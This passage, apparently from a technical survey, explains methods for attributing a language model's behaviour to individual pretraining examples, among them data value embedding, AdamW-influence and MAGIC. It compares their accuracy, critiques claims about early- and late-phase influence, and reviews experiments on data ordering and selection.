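| Llama 3.2-1B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

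The results reversed when Deng and colleagues trained with SGD instead. On a small MNIST network with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the embedding recursion reached 0.939 and AdamW-influence reached 0.447. The gap in the table therefore comes mainly from using a formula meant for a different optimizer.

In the SGD tests, the recursion's correlation was only 0.349 on the small MNIST network and 0.389 on a convolutional one, at the same learning rate Wang and colleagues used (0.01). Deng and colleagues removed images from random points in a single epoch, starting with an untrained network. This is harder than the original test, which removed them from the last of ten epochs, and closer to how language models train.

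AdamW-influence follows a removal through the parameters and both running averages at once. Write $\delta\theta$, $\delta m$ and $\delta v$ for the differences between the altered run and the original. Leaving out $z$ at step $s$ first changes the averages:

$$\delta m_s = -(1-\beta_1)\, g_{s,z}, \qquad \delta v_s \approx -2(1-\beta_2)\, g_s\, g_{s,z}$$

With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a tenth of the example's gradient enters the average of gradients at step $s$. That average still holds 9% of the gradient at the next step, 8.1% at the one after, and so on, so the example keeps moving the parameters directly after its own batch has passed. The resulting shift in the parameters also changes every later gradient, by about $\mathbf{H}_k\, \delta\theta_k$, and these changes enter the averages in turn:

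$$\delta m_k \approx \beta_1\, \delta m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, \mathbf{H}_k\, \delta\theta_k, \qquad \delta v_k \approx \beta_2\, \delta v_{k-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_k\, \mathbf{H}_k\, \delta\theta_k$$

Differentiating AdamW's update rule gives the next parameter shift in terms of $\delta m_k$ and $\delta v_k$. As with data value embedding, a single backward pass gives scores for all training examples, but the running matrix is three times as large and the arithmetic takes about three times as long. The method still replaces the Hessian with gradient outer products.

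Random projection does not work with AdamW because it mixes parameters that AdamW rescales separately. Deng and colleagues instead kept a random selection of gradient entries, and for the language models they averaged the scores from ten such selections.

Liu and Li (2026) separately derive the same three-part system in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*. They show that a change stored only in the running averages does not affect the loss until a later update turns it into a parameter shift, a delay that the SGD formula cannot represent. The effect can then grow for several steps before fading, even when training is stable.

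### Why errors grow with the learning rate and the remaining steps

AdamW-influence corrects for the optimizer, but its correlations in the table still fall as the learning rate rises. At every step, the calculation treats the optimizer's response to a small shift as linear and discards the part that depends on the square of the shift. Deng and colleagues show that the discarded part is proportional to the learning rate. Each remaining step adds such an error, which later steps carry forward to the final model.

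The GPT-2 results show the effects of both run length and learning rate. With 256-token passages, going from 512 passages to 1,024 lengthened the run from 48 updates to 96. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, this lowered the correlation of AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327 and that of the embedding recursion from 0.321 to 0.158. At $10^{-5}$, AdamW-influence fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. In the MNIST tests, it ranked examples from the same batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained, at all three learning rates tested.

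Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error from the original run alone. On the MNIST networks, its rankings correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89. The formula could help people identify which scores to distrust, but the researchers did not test it on a language model.

### Differentiating through the actual run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids most of these approximations. It gives every training example a weight $w_i$, which equals 1 in the actual run. Once the starting parameters and the data order are fixed, the final test loss is a function $f(w)$ of these weights. Training is then one long calculation, which a program can differentiate with the chain rule by working backwards through the real updates. Removing $z$ means lowering its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in loss is

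$$\ell(\theta'_T, z_{\text{test}}) - \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}}) \approx -\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_z}$$

The derivative is exact apart from rounding, but the prediction also assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight falls from 1 to 0. This is not true of every training setup. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, had to modify training algorithms to make such derivatives good predictors of the model's behaviour.

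Working backwards requires the parameters and optimizer averages from every step, and storing them all would take far too much memory. MAGIC keeps a few of these states and recomputes the rest as needed. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), this takes $T + T \log T$ training steps for a run of $T$ steps, and memory grows only as $\log T$. The paper also reports that, over a full run, a number carried backwards through the calculation grew too large for the computer to represent.

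One backward pass scores every training example, but for only one test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the full set of scores as one derivative per test example. Data value embedding needs only one backward recursion for all of them, so it is far better suited to computing influence scores for many test examples on one model.

Liu and colleagues compared MAGIC with AdamW-influence and other methods in their dattri-LLM paper. They continued training three language models on 512 passages for 16 updates, retrained without each of 50 passages, and measured the loss on 64 test passages:

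| Method | GPT-2 | Time for GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | 1,137 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | 1,265 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 846 s | 0.275 | out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, ten sets of 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 | 28 s | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, ten sets of 512 entries per layer | 0.680 | 10 s | 0.526 | 0.437 |
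| Influence function (EK-FAC, full) | 0.664 | 17 s | 0.434 | 0.402 |

The difference between 0.845 and 0.833 is too small to rank the top two methods from 50 removals in one run. AdamW-influence matched an exact derivative even though it approximates the curvature, probably because the run was so short and its learning rate so low, peaking at $10^{-5}$, that errors in the curvature had little chance to build up.

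Data value embedding scored 0.480 in Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 test, while the influence function scored 0.664 in a different test with the same peak learning rate. The tests differed in length, and neither included both methods. Still, it is quite possible that data value embedding is less accurate on models trained with AdamW than the influence function it was meant to improve on.

All these language-model tests started from pretrained models and ran for between 16 and 96 updates. Wang and colleagues' pretraining run on the Pile started from scratch and lasted more than 20,000 updates. Its peak learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, three times the highest rate in Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 tests. Since the errors grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining updates, the scores from that run are probably less accurate than those in the GPT-2 tests, especially for early examples.

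## What the scores show about early and late data in pretraining

Wang and colleagues used data value embedding to find which parts of a pretraining run most influence the finished model. They trained Pythia-410M from scratch on 1% of the Pile and scored each training example by its influence on the final model's validation loss on the Pile. They averaged the scores within each batch and plotted the averages in training order.

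### Three phases of influence

The averages start very high, while the loss is falling fast. They soon drop and stay low through the early and middle parts of the run, then climb gradually back to a high level by the end. Wang and colleagues call these periods the high-impact warmup phase, the low-impact basin and the gradual ascent.

The proposed explanation depends on the size of an example's gradient and how much later training erodes its effect. Gradients start out large and unstable, then shrink quickly over the first 2,000 steps. An early example therefore makes a large contribution, and the smaller gradients that follow cannot erode all of it. After step 2,000, gradients shrink much more slowly, so examples make contributions of similar size and the number of remaining steps matters more. Examples in the basin are followed by much more training than late examples, so more of their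 effect is eroded.

Wang and colleagues used influence checkpointing to follow the same groups of examples through the training run. The earliest examples lost a lot of influence but still ended with more than later ones. Examples from the basin gradually lost influence until they had less than the examples that came after them.

Wang and colleagues argue that this decline differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. Their reason is that an example loses the most influence when later examples resemble it. A low score in the basin may therefore mean that the model had many chances to learn the material and knows it well. But opposing gradients reduce influence as much as similar ones do, so a falling score alone isn't enough to tell repetition from forgetting.

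The three phases also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch, both on 1% of the Pile and for three epochs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When they started from the published GPT-2, which was already pretrained, the final rise appeared again during three more epochs on WikiText-103 but not during further training on the Pile. They attribute the rise on WikiText-103 to overfitting on a small dataset. The pattern is therefore best supported for models trained from scratch, and may not hold when developers continue training an existing model on new data.

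One WikiText-103 example shows how the basin can affect individual scores. The test text, about a military video game, was an exact copy of a training text, so one would expect that training text to score highest. It did after the second and third epochs, but after the first, a different text, about the history of war, ranked highest. Wang and colleagues explain that the copy had fallen in the basin during the first epoch, and later training had eroded its influence. This is plausible, but an error in the estimates could produce the same ranking, and they do not report checking this by retraining with either text removed.

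### From high scores to important data

Wang and colleagues infer from the curve that data selection matters most very early and late in pretraining. There are several reasons to doubt this, all deduced from their published setup rather than tested in new experiments.

Wang and colleagues divided the scores by the learning rate before plotting them, to compare batches fairly. This removes the factor $\eta_s$ from the unrolled estimate, so the plot shows how much an example would matter if every step had the same learning rate. Multiplying by $\eta_s$ again gives the estimated effect of removing the example, and $\eta_s$ is small in both phases where the plotted scores are high. If the learning rate rose linearly over the 2,000 warmup steps, it was a twentieth of its peak at step 100, so the plot inflates an example's effect there twentyfold relative to an example at the peak learning rate.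 If the cosine decay that followed ended at zero, the plot inflates effects about fortyfold at the point nine-tenths of the way through the decay. A plot of the estimated removal effects could look very different, and the final rise might become a fall.

The large early gradients also matter less than the explanation suggests. AdamW's rescaling and a cap on gradient size kept the early steps from growing in proportion to the gradients, but the SGD formula behind the scores assumes they did. The early scores are also the least reliable, because their errors build up over the most steps.

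The basin can still be an important part of training despite its low scores. If thousands of texts there teach the same thing, each can have a score near zero even though removing them all would seriously damage the model.

### Selecting data only at certain times

To test their inference, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with online data selection switched on at different times. At each step with selection on, the program drew twice as many candidates as the batch needed and kept the half whose gradients were closest in direction to the gradient of a small validation batch. At all other steps, it drew the batch at random.

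Selecting data only during steps 1 to 2,000 and after step 20,000 achieved 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout training, and Wang and colleagues report that it cut the extra computation by more than a factor of five. Selecting only in the first phase, which they put at less than 4% of training, achieved about half of the improvement.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the first phase lasts 2,000 steps, as the rest of the paper suggests, and the whole run lasts $T$ steps, then early and late selection together cover $T - 18{,}000$ steps.

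| Published figure | Implied length of the run |
|---|---|
| The first phase takes less than 4% of training | more than 50,000 steps |
| Early and late selection take less than half of training | less than 36,000 steps |
| Early and late selection cut the extra computation more than fivefold | less than 22,500 steps |

The figures can all be right only if the early-only run selected data for fewer than 900 steps, which is less than half the length of the other run's early window. If the run really lasted more than 50,000 steps, early and late selection together covered over 64% of it and saved at most about a third of the extra computation.

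Even if the figures are right, the experiment does not test the influence curve directly. The curve shows the average influence of a batch, but the benefit of selection depends on how much the candidates differ. If every candidate is equally influential, choosing among them achieves nothing, however high the average. The selection rule also used the similarity of current gradients rather than data value embeddings. The experiment is good evidence that selection need not run throughout training, which is useful because selection takes a lot of compute. A fairer test of the curve would compare early and late selection with selection for the same number of steps in the middle of training.

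Wang and colleagues add that the model trains on the entire dataset under every strategy, and that selection only changes which batches get priority. If so, the examples skipped early must appear later. The experiment therefore compares different orders of the same data, and some of the benefit may come from what the model trains on last.

### Other ways to measure timing

Later studies measure different quantities, so their curves need not match. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, did not use a test loss at all. They measured how far each update moved the model towards its own final parameters. If $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ is the update at step $t$, its contribution is the reduction in squared distance:

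$$\|\theta_T - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta_T - \theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\,\Delta_t^{\top}(\theta_T - \theta_t) - \|\Delta_t\|^2$$

Researchers used public checkpoints from 18 Pythia training runs to estimate how far each batch moved a model toward its final parameters, and divided that movement among the examples in the batch. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Until about step 70,000, almost no examples moved the model away from its final parameters, but 8–10% did near the end.

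This is nearly the reverse of Wang and colleagues' curve, with a peak where one might expect the basin. The two results are compatible because an update can move the parameters a long way without changing the loss much. Part of the late decline also comes from how the measure is defined. Its first term includes the remaining distance to the final parameters, which falls to zero by the end of training, so even very useful late updates cannot score highly.

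Nishida and colleagues also found that the most influential kinds of text changed during training. In the first half, texts about science and computing were common among the lowest contributors. Later, their share of the top contributors grew, while books and literature became more common among the lowest. The shift was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds. It did not appear consistently when they scored examples by their effect on the loss for particular subjects, so it may depend on using distance to the final parameters as the measure.

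In-Run Data Shapley, the method from *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, shows a similar shift using a test loss. According to Nishida and colleagues' summary, general web text contributed more to performance on mathematical text early in training than later, while scientific papers and computer code had disproportionately high value.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that an example can switch from helpful to harmful during training. They sampled many slightly different versions of a model around each checkpoint and measured whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together across these versions. In a small network that learned to classify living things, training on a dog helped with a sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but became harmful when it began to separate mammals from birds.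 Influence peaked at these transitions, and briefly leaving out an example did the most damage when its influence was at its peak.

Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. When Lee and colleagues studied it in Pythia models, the influence of induction examples on one another began to change after only 128 steps, grew until about step 30,000 and then fell. In a separate intervention, they gave induction patterns more weight. This sped up the development of induction much more when they did it just as the ability began to form than when they did it earlier.

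A single average over all validation text would hide such changes. An example that helped the model through a transition can also have a low data value embedding score if later data would have taught the model the same thing by the end of training. The score measures influence on the final model, so finding when an ability depended on particular data also requires computing scores against earlier checkpoints.

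### Experiments that change the order

Researchers can test how much timing matters more directly by moving the same data to different parts of a run. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture rich in computer code. They put the code-rich mixture in a different tenth of each run and measured the final loss on similar text. They repeated this with three learning-rate schedules.

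To predict the best position for the code-rich data, the researchers measured a finished model's loss on its training batches, in their original order. This retrospective loss was high for early batches, whose effects had largely worn off. Under all three schedules, the best place for the code-rich data was the tenth of training with the lowest retrospective loss.

High-quality data sometimes worked best before the end of training. When one schedule cut the learning rate by a factor of 100 after 70% of training, the code-rich data worked best just before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly after it. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the retrospective loss rose in the final steps. In a separate test, Bergsma and colleagues continued training a model with 3.9 billion parameters, and high-quality data worked better in the middle of this extra training than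 at the end.

Their explanation uses AdamW's weight decay, set by $\lambda$. Because the parameters shrink slightly at every step, their final values are a weighted sum of all the updates, and update $i$ has the weight

$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

This looks much like a data value embedding with weight decay in place of curvature. Unlike Wang and colleagues' plot, it includes the learning rate $\eta_i$, so updates during warmup or at the very end of a decay to zero get little weight. These weights alone did not fully predict the retrospective loss, so Bergsma and colleagues added a correction for early updates, which also lose their effect as the model changes.

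These experiments support part of the gradual ascent, since data generally had more effect later in training as long as the learning rate stayed high enough. They don't support putting the best data in the warmup phase. But they varied when the model saw data for only one skill, and the first steps could still matter for general language ability in ways the test would miss.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction with the learning rate. Its developers tested two learning rate schedules, each with and without a larger share of carefully chosen data in the last 10% of training. The larger share produced the highest benchmark score of the four runs when the learning rate stayed constant until the last 10% and then fell, but it lowered the score slightly when the learning rate followed a cosine curve. The developers suspect that the cosine schedule's learning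 rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that data order helps most with schedules that lower the learning rate in a final phase.

There is some direct evidence that early order matters too. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that training on easy text before harder text, then switching to random order, could improve the final model. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with several easy-to-hard orders of the same Pile samples. The models all went through the same broad learning phases, and the order mainly changed which data fell in each phase. This suggests that the phases depend mostly on the training process rather than the data order, so moving a text to a different phase changes what the model can learn from it.

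### Choosing what to train on next

Influence scores can also be used to choose the order of training examples. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) sorted the examples by influence, and models trained this way beat models trained in random order by more than 10 percentage points on benchmarks. The work appeared in the proceedings of BabyLM, a project on training language models with small amounts of text, so the gain may not carry over to large pretraining runs.

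Deng and colleagues studied how far ahead a selection method should estimate an example's effect. At each step, their method draws a group of candidates, uses AdamW-influence to estimate how much each would improve the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on the best ones. With $K = 0$, the estimate covers only the immediate effect. With $K$ equal to the number of remaining steps, the method estimates influence on the final model, as data value embedding does. A larger $K$ includes more of an example's later effects, but errors also have more steps to build up.

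They tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps on a small digit classifier. The best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. Since 25 was the longest horizon they tried, a longer one might have worked better at the lowest learning rate. In all four of their main comparisons, two of which fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, selecting data with a short horizon worked as well as or better than selecting it with scores from a complete earlier run. An accurate short-term estimate can evidently be more useful for choosing data than an inaccurate estimate of the final effect.

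Better estimates would still leave the problem of choosing what a model should train on next. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the most influential past examples are not necessarily the right choice. Data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, and data that has contributed nothing so far may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. The value of new data therefore depends on the current model, the rest of the data mixture and the amount of training left.

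Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to find general properties of useful or harmful data, then testing those properties on new data. Some candidate properties come from the lowest-scoring Pile examples in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which included configuration files full of numbers, images written out pixel by pixel, and maths problems that all began with the same words. Wang and colleagues considered such texts potentially harmful, but a low score does not establish that removing all similar texts would help. Matlin and colleagues would compare a filter based on such a property with simpler filters that use the same total compute, counting the compute needed to calculate the influence scores.
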